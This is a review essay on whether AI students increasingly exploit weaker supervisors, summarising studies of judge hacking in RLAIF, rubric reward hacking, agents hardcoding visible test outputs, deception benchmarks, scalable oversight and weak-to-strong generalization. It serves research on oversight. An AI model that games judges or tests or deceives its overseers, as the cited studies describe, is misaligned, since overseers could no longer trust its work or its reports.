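*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a student model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution without the reference answer and voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The student's reward was the fraction of votes in its favour. The judge solved about 66% of the problems when it tried them itself. The student started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

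The student's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. A student rewarded by an automatic answer checker reached about 77%. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the student learned to exploit it sooner.

This agrees with the original trend, but only the judge varied. A weaker judge is both further behind the student and worse at judging in absolute terms, and either could explain the faster exploitation. Kenton and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the gap, writing that it "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

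They also show that a judge can stay reliable for longer without becoming a more capable model. In their debate training, the student's model also plays a critic that attacks each solution before the judge votes. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer, and an extra round of debate made up for a weaker judge. Slower training may explain part of this difference, since debate used a learning rate four times lower. The critic also needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length.

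### The judge's ability or the gap?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, set out to separate these two explanations. Judge hacking depends on how far the judge is ahead of or behind the student under the gap account, and on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, however capable the student is, under the judge account. Testing between them requires judge-student pairs with similar gaps but different judges.

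The students were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The task was GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. After some fine-tuning on worked solutions, the students solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Seven of the eight judges were at least as large as the students they judged: Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama models of 3 and 8 billion, and OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion. The eighth, Qwen3-0.6B, judged only the larger student. There were 12 student-judge pairs, each with two to four training runs.

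The judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and classified the final answer as correct ("yes") or incorrect ("no"). The reward was based on how strongly it favored "yes" over "no". The student generated eight answers to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the average for that problem.

Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it passed 80% of right answers, and then kept the threshold fixed. The main measure compares the share of wrong answers that pass later, FPR (the false positive rate), with the share that passed at the start, FPR₀:

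fooled fraction = (FPR − FPR₀) ÷ (1 − FPR₀)

A fooled fraction of 0 means that wrong answers pass no more often than before training, and 1 means that they all pass. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller student, the false positive rate rose from about 0.27 to 0.86, so the fooled fraction was about 0.8. Wang measured pace as the number of steps the fooled fraction took to reach 0.3 and 0.5, and depth as its average over steps 101 to 150.

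The students mostly learned to convince the judge rather than to solve more problems. No pair's average accuracy on held-out problems rose by more than four percentage points, but the share of answers the judge accepted rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller student's held-out answers rose from 68% to 100% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. When Wang rewarded right answers directly, the larger student's accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to the judging. The smaller student did not detectably improve even when rewarded directly for right answers.

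The strongest Qwen judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about three children who drew pictures. The larger student correctly finds that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. Nothing suggests that the student had worked out the right total, so this error might well not count toward the deception score.

Four of the judges trained both students, so the more capable student can be compared with the less capable one under the same supervisor. This comparison matters most for the original trend.

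| Judge | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3: 0.5B student | Steps to 0.3: 1.5B student | Depth: 0.5B student | Depth: 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.0 | 17.0 | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 | 34.4 | 0.834 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.4 | 22.5 | 0.816 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 | 44.8 | 0.374 | 0.414 |

The results depend heavily on the judge, while the student's capability has a small and inconsistent effect. Under three of the four judges, the more capable student took longer to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 and ended with a slightly or clearly lower fraction, the reverse of the original trend. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the difference in final fooled fraction disappears once Wang corrects for answers that the scoring program misread. The more capable student did reach 0.5 much sooner under this judge, after about 90 steps compared with an estimated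 192 for the less capable one. But these runs settled just below 0.5, so a small difference in the fraction can produce a large difference in timing.

Wang measures the gap as the judge's lead over the student, which is the reverse of the capability gap used so far:

judge's lead = logit(AUC) − logit(student's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The AUC is the probability that the judge rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On this scale, the 3-billion Qwen judge led the smaller student by 2.40, and the 7-billion judge led the larger student by 1.49. The gap account predicts that the smaller student should take at least as long to fool its judge as the larger student does. Instead, the smaller student reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner and ended at 0.82, compared with 0.41 for the larger student. A second comparison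 of two judge-student pairs, also chosen in advance, gave the same result.

Across all 12 pairs, the judge's AUC predicted the outcome better than its lead did.

| Outcome | Rank correlation with judge's AUC (95% interval) | Rank correlation with judge's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Steps to 0.3 | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

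This favours the judge account, particularly for depth, but Wang is right not to call it settled. The lead equals the logit of the AUC minus a constant for each student, and there are only two students, so the two predictors largely rise and fall together. The interval for the difference between the correlations reaches zero for both outcomes. The intervals also assume that the pairs are independent, but the pairs share judges and students.

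A judge's ability depends on more than its size. Within each family, the student fooled the larger judge less deeply, but the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges from different families ended at 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo-2) against the same student.

The pair with the smallest judge comes closest to the situation in the original trend. Wang compared Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.39 times as many parameters as its student, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge on the same student. With the smaller judge, the student reached 0.3 after 18 steps instead of 17, and the depth was 0.980 instead of 0.965, so there is no sign that a smaller judge fails sooner. However, the smaller judge solved 58.5% of the problems, close to its student's 61%, so it was not clearly weaker. It also came from a different family, and the depth with the comparison judge was already so close to 1 that the smaller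 judge could barely have raised it.

The study therefore provides little evidence about students that are far more capable than their judges. It tested two student sizes, one three times as large as the other, on one task. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and the training had no penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Wang also cites a wider comparison by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, which ICLR 2026 did not accept. They varied both student and judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing, and found that the judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was far larger than the student.

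### Three student sizes under one weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept the judge fixed and used larger students. The students answered medical questions, each with a rubric listing weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted fraction of criteria met. The researchers used a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the judge's mistakes.

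Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the student had newly gained credit and asked how many of those credits were undeserved:

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ all newly credited criteria

Both counts use the rubric's weights. The rate is probably an underestimate, because all three panel models must reject a criterion. The rate rose from 39% to 65% over training for the student with 7 billion parameters. For students of 14 and 32 billion parameters from the same Qwen2.5 family, it also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel judged the larger students' answers to be better, but undeserved credit made up the same proportion of their new gains.

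Changing the judge had a much larger effect. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the 7-billion-parameter student, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. In a second set of runs on science questions, the rate rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one.

This is the most direct evidence against growth with student size in recent language models, since the three students share a family, a judge, a set of questions and a training recipe. However, each size had only one run, and the larger students trained for slightly fewer steps. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is weaker than the panel and agreed with it on 83% of medical criteria, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether it could answer the questions better than the students. The judge also had the rubric, which the students did not see, and it may be easier to check whether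 an answer mentions a drug interaction than to know that it should.

Even a good judge misses some errors because the rubric doesn't cover them. After the student was trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without the rubric. The trained student's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Better judging could not correct this, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer.

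### Two earlier results that seem to disagree

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found the clearest growth with capability, four years before these studies. The researchers built nine flawed reward functions across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They trained neural networks on the flawed rewards, varying network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task, and measured how well the networks did on the true reward.

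The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly at a particular network size. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road permanently. This raised the average speed, but the average journey time also rose because the stopped car never arrived. Any trend drawn from the smaller networks would have failed to predict this sudden change.

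In the other four cases, the flawed reward did no such harm. Larger networks playing the Atari game, for example, flew more skilfully and scored better on both rewards. Whether a more capable student does worse under a flawed reward therefore depends on whether its extra capability lets it exploit a flaw in that reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found almost no effect of student size in language models. They had one large reward model stand in for human judgement. Smaller reward models learned from its labels and then served as the judge, so the researchers could see when the judge's score rose while the true score fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

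true score = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's outputs have moved from where they started. The score rises at first, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls. Larger judges had a smaller β and nearly the same α. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 2.7 to 4.5, so training can go further before it starts to do harm.

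Changing the student's size had no comparable effect. Students of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same distance, and the difference between the judge's score and the true score was almost the same for both, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger student to exploit the judge faster. The larger student started out better and gained less. The judge in the main comparison had only 12 million parameters, a hundred times fewer than the smaller student and five hundred times fewer than the larger one, so a large size gap between student and judge did not by itself produce the growth. Results with a judge of 3 billion parameters were similar.

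They tested only two student sizes and call for a closer look. They also warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the pattern might not hold in models that are. Wang writes that Gao and colleagues reported other internal findings that contradict the policy-size result, but Gao and colleagues' remark is about how much data reward models of different sizes need.

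The two papers may conflict less than they appear to. Pan and colleagues varied network size at least a hundredfold, while Gao and colleagues varied the student fivefold, Mahmoud and colleagues less than fivefold and Wang threefold. Experiments over such narrow ranges could easily miss a gradual trend, or an abrupt change that begins outside them. The students and supervisors in the original experiments span more than a fiftyfold range. But Pan and colleagues' networks learned each task from scratch, so size largely determined what they could do at all, whereas a language model already has most of its ability before it starts on the task.

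Smaller models can also be more easily misled. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* and found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer.

More recent work on code again suggests growth. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models, including Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on programming tests with deliberate loopholes. They began the project after noticing that larger models started to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. In the main experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

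Before this model began to cheat often, it became better at working out whether code was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how to exploit the difference. When the researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity linked to these abilities, the model cheated less. These results are stronger evidence than any from the original experiments that a student can learn where its supervisor fails to check. However, the supervisor was a test program with three planted loopholes rather than a less capable model with gaps in its knowledge.

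### Comparisons across released models

Researchers can also look for the trend by testing whether more capable models misbehave more among those already released. This covers a wide range of ability with little effort, but the two recent benchmarks of this kind produced different results.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The measure is

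reward hacking gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was close to the failure rate on the hidden ones. A smaller gap therefore mostly means that the stronger models wrote better programs, which does not clearly contradict the original trend.

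It also means that the visible tests missed nearly all the remaining failures, whether a weak or a strong model wrote the program. Because the share of failures that go unchecked was already close to its maximum for weak models, SpecBench cannot show whether that share grows with capability, but it does show that unchecked failures become less frequent.

Few of the failures involved deliberate cheating. In one that did, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Much more often, an agent wrote features that worked individually but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Many such failures probably belong in the original study's category of cases where neither the student nor the supervisor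 knows the answer.

The gap depended heavily on the length of the task. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. Features can interact in many more ways in a longer program, and the visible tests cover a smaller share of those interactions. This resembles a supervisor falling behind because the work gets harder while the student stays the same.

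*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to ordinary deception. An agent receives the relevant facts, such as that a file does not exist, and a judge model checks whether the agent's report or actions misrepresent them. Each of the 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and a version that adds a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a reward for success or a reviewer who checks only that the paperwork is complete. The researchers tested nine models and compared the results with each model's score on a separate benchmark of similar work.

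The relation between capability and deception depended on the task. More capable models generally deceived less when they used tools and reported the results, but slightly more in coding. In long tasks, models given an inducement to deceive did so 87% of the time on average, and so many were near 100% that capability could make little visible difference. The direction also differed between companies. In coding tasks with an inducement, Claude Haiku 4.5 deceived in 28%, while the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived in 68% and 64%. DeepSeek's more capable V4-Pro deceived in 22%, compared with 44% for V4-Flash.

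The ease of checking may matter more. The rate under inducement was 37% in software engineering, where tests can expose a false report, and 74% in medicine and the life sciences. These fields differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Neither benchmark isolates the capability gap. To do that, researchers would have to train students of different ability under one supervisor and change nothing else. Released models differ in their original training data, their reinforcement learning, and how hard their developers worked to remove this sort of behaviour. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more recent safety training, and the two effects can cancel. If greater capability alone raised a model's deception rate by 10 percentage points and better safety training lowered it by 15, a comparison of released models would show a fall of 5 points, and greater capability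 would appear to reduce deception.

The nine models are also not all independent observations. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 behaved much alike in *DECEPEVAL* despite different capability scores, probably because they share much of their training. Since the nine models come from only five developers, they may be little more informative than five independent models.

The table lists what each study changed. Gao and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues, and Wang each appear twice because they varied both the judge and the student.

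| Study | What varied | Range | Measure | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a weaker judge | Reward rising while accuracy and the judge's reliability fall | Faster exploitation of the weaker judge |
| Wang | Judge | Eight judges, 0.6B to 8B | Fooled fraction | Deeper exploitation of judges with lower AUC |
| Wang | Student | 0.5B and 1.5B | Fooled fraction | Small and mixed |
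| Mahmoud and colleagues | Judge | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B | Undeserved share of new credit | Rises in training only under the weaker judge |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Student | 7B, 14B and 32B | Undeserved share of new credit | Same rise of about 25 points at each size |
| Gao and colleagues | Judge | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Judge's score against true score | More over-optimisation of smaller judges |
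| Gao and colleagues | Student | 1.2B and 6B | Judge's score against true score | Almost none |
| Pan and colleagues | Student | 100-fold to 10,000-fold, by task | True reward | Worse with size in five of nine cases, abruptly in four |
| Beigi and colleagues | Student | 1.5B to 32B | Explicit reasoning about the tests | Appeared in larger models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Released model | Coding agents of differing MMLU score | Visible minus hidden pass rate | Smaller gap in more capable models |
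| *DECEPEVAL* | Released model | Nine models from five developers | Deception rate | Lower with capability in tool use, slightly higher in coding, unclear in long tasks |

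## Can the trend be extended to students more capable than humans?

Yang and colleagues present their trend as a warning about people who will supervise superhuman AI. Their experiments stop well short of that case, since the most capable supervisor was OPT-6.7B and the largest student was LLaMA-3-70B. The worry still applies to superhuman students, because any student that knows more than its supervisor can make mistakes the supervisor won't notice. The rising curve is much harder to extend, because the deception score has a ceiling and a student far ahead of its supervisor may fail in ways the score doesn't count.

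### A ceiling on the score

If a student knew every answer, the unchecked region would contain every case the supervisor does not know, and the deception score would be the share of flips that the supervisor could not judge.

Suppose the supervisor doesn't know 60% of the cases that the reference student gets right. A student whose answers flip at random among these cases would then score 0.60, slightly above 0.58, the highest value that Yang and colleagues print. If the supervisor knew all but 20% of the cases, the same score would mean that answers flipped six times as often in the cases it didn't know as in those it did. A high score for a superhuman student would therefore show little unless we also knew what share of the cases its supervisor could judge.

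The score also becomes less sensitive to changes in behaviour as it approaches 1. With the same 60% base share, selectivity ratios of 3, 6 and 12 give scores of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.95. Doubling the ratio from 6 to 12 raises the score by only 0.05, which is too little to detect reliably with 150 flips per score.

Once a student knows everything, the unchecked region can't grow with capability, though it can still grow if the tasks get harder. If the supervisor can't judge any of the cases, every flip is unchecked, so the score is 1 whether the student flips three answers in a million or half of them.

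Nobody could calculate the score for most such tasks because the correct labels would be missing. A few fields, such as formal mathematics, have other ways to check an answer.

### Several curves through the same points

A forecast depends on what is plotted on the horizontal axis, and the obvious choices give very different curves. Under explicit conflict with GPT-2 XL as supervisor, the score rose by 0.18 between OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, a difference of four billion parameters, and by 0.30 between OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B, a difference of less than one billion. Extrapolating from that last step by parameter count would give a score above 1 within another billion parameters.

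Accuracy has the opposite problem because it can't exceed 100%. A student can beat a supervisor that is right on 96% of cases by at most four points, so a superhuman student and an ordinary good one would have almost the same accuracy.

Even with a suitable axis, a few points can't determine the curve. Suppose three students have gaps of 1, 2 and 3 in some unit and scores of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36 (all invented). Two simple formulas fit them well:

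- straight line: score = 0.127 + 0.08 × gap
- levelling curve: score = 0.6 × gap ÷ (gap + 2)

| Gap | Invented score | Straight line | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 6 | | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 10 | | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 15 | | 1.33 (impossible) | 0.53 |

The two formulas differ by at most 0.013 at the three known points, with the largest difference at a gap of 2. Telling them apart there by two standard errors would take about 4,700 flips, more than the 4,000 test cases in the main experiments. At a gap of 10, however, one formula predicts that nearly all flips are unchecked, while the other predicts that half are.

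The reported scores allow a small test of extrapolation. If Mistral-7B is assumed to be exactly as selective as OPT-6.7B, its predicted score under implicit conflict is close to its actual score. Under explicit conflict, the predicted score is 0.37 and the actual score was 0.58, an error of about 0.2 after a single step between two models of nearly the same size.

### Skill that rises and then stops

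Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured capability in rating points. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to evade it, and they gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

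Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. If the evader is 400 points ahead, the chance is about 9%.

Engels and colleagues proposed that skill at any such game depends on a model's general ability g in three stages:

- below g₁, the model can't really play, and its skill stays flat
- between g₁ and g₂, skill rises by α points for each point of general ability
- above g₂, more ability brings no benefit, and skill is flat again

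The slope α differs from task to task. So do the two turning points.

The first test used a counting game in which two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the predicted pattern, with some scatter among the weaker models. Once a model had found the winning strategy, greater capability no longer helped.

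A researcher who tested only models in the rising stage would see a straight line, with no sign of where it ends. Engels and colleagues chose among four shapes with the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty of 2 for each extra parameter. Including a plateau that no tested model has reached adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the procedure leaves it out. This is sensible for describing the data, but the choice of a straight line is not evidence that the line continues. The opposite danger is an abrupt change just beyond the tested range, as happened with the flawed rewards in the experiments of Pan and colleagues.

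In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third model judged which was right. On three of four question sets, judges with higher general ratings did better, but debaters with higher ratings did not. On the fourth, BoolQ, neither role improved much with general ability. If more capable debaters also did no better with a human judge, more capable students would be no harder to supervise through debate, a clear exception to the trend in the deception score.

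I would not put much weight yet on extending the trend to students more capable than humans. Each question set had only 20 questions, and the debaters were instructed to argue a side but not trained to persuade the judge. The models' general ratings spanned about 270 points, but the published success estimates are for a model 400 points ahead and assume no plateau. The estimate for debate is 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who guessed.

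The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Engels and colleagues suspect that some of the scatter reflects what people like rather than ability. The ratings would stop measuring ability once people could no longer judge the students' answers, which is the case in question here. Engels and colleagues also left training on weak labels, the setting of the original trend, for future work.

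### How people differ from small models

GPT-2 labels a case in a single pass, while a person can take an hour, look things up, run the code and ask a colleague. The help available therefore strongly affects which cases a person "knows" and which fall in the unchecked region.

*FormalJudge* (2026) used Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters as judges to try to detect deception in the task records of agents built on the same four models. Unaided judges were substantially less accurate on larger agents. In the assisted version, the judge only extracted simple facts from the record, and a logic solver worked out what followed from them. This method's advantage increased with agent size, and on the largest agents even the smallest judge with the solver did far better than the best unaided method.

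Tools like this move cases out of the unchecked region, but only where someone can state the rule to check. A solver can check whether an agent's report contradicts its log, but not whether a reply to a distressed person is kind. People also get tired, and a labeller with a thousand cases and a close deadline may not spend an hour on any of them.

Human errors may be harder to correct than a small model's. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses students and supervisors that use linear regression. It finds that a student can filter out much of its supervisor's random noise, but that anything the supervisor cannot represent limits what the student can learn. Many human errors probably come from what people cannot represent, not from random noise. For example, if most people find a confident wrong answer more convincing than a hesitant right one, collecting more labels will repeat that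 preference rather than average it out.

Burns and colleagues also warn that a difference in pretraining may make today's results look better than they should. A future student will have read enormous amounts of human writing, so it may be very good at predicting what people will think, mistakes included. The large models in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting GPT-2.

The other difference is that today's students have often seen the tasks in some form before. Simple science questions and their answers are common on the internet, and so are discussions of what counts as harmful. A superhuman student's most important abilities might never appear in its training text, for instance because it acquired them through reinforcement learning. Those abilities could be harder to bring out with weak labels.

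Burns and colleagues found some encouraging evidence when they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. A simple classifier on top of those models recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the performance gap, so weak labels can draw out knowledge that was not expressed in words during pretraining.

The trend may also depend on the form of the task. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* criticizes existing weak-to-strong experiments for mostly using binary classification, which is quite unlike practical alignment work. A student that writes a long program can go wrong in many more ways than one that chooses between two prewritten answers, and the supervisor may not even know which part of the program to examine.

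### Would a strong enough student copy its supervisor?

In an essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, the alignment researcher Demski (2025) argues that the method must fail if the gap between student and supervisor becomes large enough. On this view, a student surpasses its supervisor only because it can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without making other errors. Demski compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. A powerful enough reader could predict the typos too, just as a powerful enough student could predict the supervisor's mistakes, and training on the supervisor's labels would reward the student for doing so.

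Being somewhat more capable is not enough for this. In Demski's example, a supervisor believes that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. Labels drawn from it one at a time look like the flips of a fair coin. A student may be able to represent both of the supervisor's theories and many others, yet still lack the theory that the coin is fair, in which case it can't imitate the labels. Emulators of old game consoles are similar, since they need far more computing power than the consoles had. (A reader of the essay objected that this supervisor would really produce all heads or all tails. The example does depend on drawing each flip separately.)

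Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors, which goes against Demski's prediction over the range they tested. But Demski's argument concerns the limit, which depends on the amount of data as well as the capability gap. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the capability gap was large.

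Mathematical results show that a student's improvement over its supervisor depends heavily on the details of training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks, where wider networks are stronger. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error cuts the student's to a quarter. With a different stopping time or target, the student improves less or not at all. For squared loss, Xu and colleagues give a condition under which a larger student is better able to surpass its supervisor because it approaches a kind of average over possible supervisors. This average removes erratic errors but keeps those that all the supervisors share.

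If a superhuman student did start to copy its supervisor, the deception score could fall. Suppose the supervisor doesn't know the answers to 400 of 1,000 cases, and labels 200 of those 400 correctly and 200 wrongly. Both students in the table would know all 1,000 answers after training on correct labels, and both lose answers at random to a second goal.

| | Student that resists the errors | Student that copies the errors |
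|---|---|---|
| Cases the reference student gets right | 1,000 | 800 |
| Of these, in the unchecked region | 400 | 200 |
| Deception score | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The copying student has the better score, although it was already wrong on 200 cases that its supervisor can't judge. It made those errors before the second goal, so none counts as a flip. The absolute score would include them all, and would be 1 for this student. The two scores could therefore move in opposite directions just as supervision failed.

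A student that doesn't copy isn't necessarily safe either, because disagreement with the supervisor guarantees an improvement only under special conditions. Osooli and colleagues derive a bound for squared error that needs none of those conditions, but it becomes weaker as the misfit grows:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error can be as high as 0.45 under the general bound. Under the conditions of Charikar and colleagues, it is at most 0.15. If the misfit grows to 0.20, the general bound rises to 0.80.

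Demski adds that the usual explanation for weak-to-strong generalization stops applying at about the human level. If weak labels work by pointing the student to good behaviour it has already read about, the best behaviour they can elicit is roughly the best that people have written down. Success beyond this point would need another explanation, such as useful tendencies built into the network's architecture. The limit applies only to what the labels can elicit, and a model may still acquire superhuman skills through other training. As a partial remedy, Demski suggests limiting the total influence of the supervisor's labels, however many there are.

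### Oversight that improved as the gap widened

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found a trend in the opposite direction by changing what the weak model does. They used peer prediction, a method from economics for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A weak model, which the paper calls the expert, doesn't judge any of the answers. It estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's. The second participant earns

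score = ln(probability after reading its answer) − ln(probability before)

The answer's author earns about 1.39 if the answer raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, and loses about 0.69 if it misleads the expert and the probability falls to 0.05. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict what other informed participants will say.

The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the participants between 2 and 27 billion. Some participants had instructions to deceive, and Qiu and colleagues tested how well the scores separated them from the honest ones. The separation was better the larger the participants were relative to the expert, even when they were more than 100 times its size. An ordinary model judge did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times as large as itself.

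They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the truth alone gains little from a witness. A juror who can't has to rely on the testimony, so an honest witness helps a lot and a liar does a lot of harm, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

The scores also worked as a training signal. An 8-billion-parameter model had learned to give deceptive answers, and training on scores from a 135-million-parameter expert restored most of its lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge restored less.

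Results improved unevenly as the gap between expert and participant grew. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest version of a participant outscored the deceptive one on 54% of questions when the participant was the same model as the expert, and on 80% when it had 3 billion parameters. But with a 3-billion-parameter expert, the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter participant outscored the deceptive one on only 44% of questions. The correlation between score and accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

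Collusion is the more serious limit for superhuman students. When at least half of the participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert rewarded deception. A 360-million-parameter expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Several copies of one superhuman model might well share the same falsehoods without conspiring.

Most of the deception resulted from a prompt. Qiu and colleagues saw the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead through reinforcement learning, but Chandna and colleagues later found major bugs in the paper that model comes from. These results don't refute the trend in the deception score, which concerns training on a supervisor's labels, but they do show that a wider gap doesn't necessarily make every kind of supervision worse.

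### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A supervisor who can't judge an answer can still ask the question again and compare the answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If a student picks the wrong one half the time, five attempts will disagree about 94% of the time, and the supervisor will know that at least one is wrong. If the student picks the wrong answer 99% of the time, five attempts will disagree only about 5% of the time. How easily people can catch a superhuman student's errors therefore depends partly on how consistent those errors are.

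Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its answers around that average. They call variance divided by error the "error-incoherence", which is 0 if all the error is bias and 1 if all of it is variance. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question.

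Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become more erratic, although this trend was noisy. Errors were also more erratic when models reasoned for longer. Averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers and did not change the bias, as theory predicts.

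If errors on hard tasks keep becoming more erratic, repeated questioning would expose more of a superhuman student's mistakes than the deception score implies. But the benchmarks had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what the trainers wanted. A weak supervisor's wrong labels create such a mismatch, and Hägele and colleagues expect the consistent error from a mismatch to dominate as models improve, because greater capability removes the other kinds of error.

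In an invented example, a student's average answer is off by 0.2, half because of its supervisor's labels and half because of its own limitations, and its variance is 0.04. Its mean squared error is 0.2² + 0.04 = 0.08, half of which comes from variance. A more capable student has no limitations of its own and a variance of only 0.001, but the labels still put its average answer off by 0.1. Its mean squared error is 0.1² + 0.001 = 0.011, and only 9% of that comes from variance. The rest is consistent error, which asking the same question repeatedly can't reveal.

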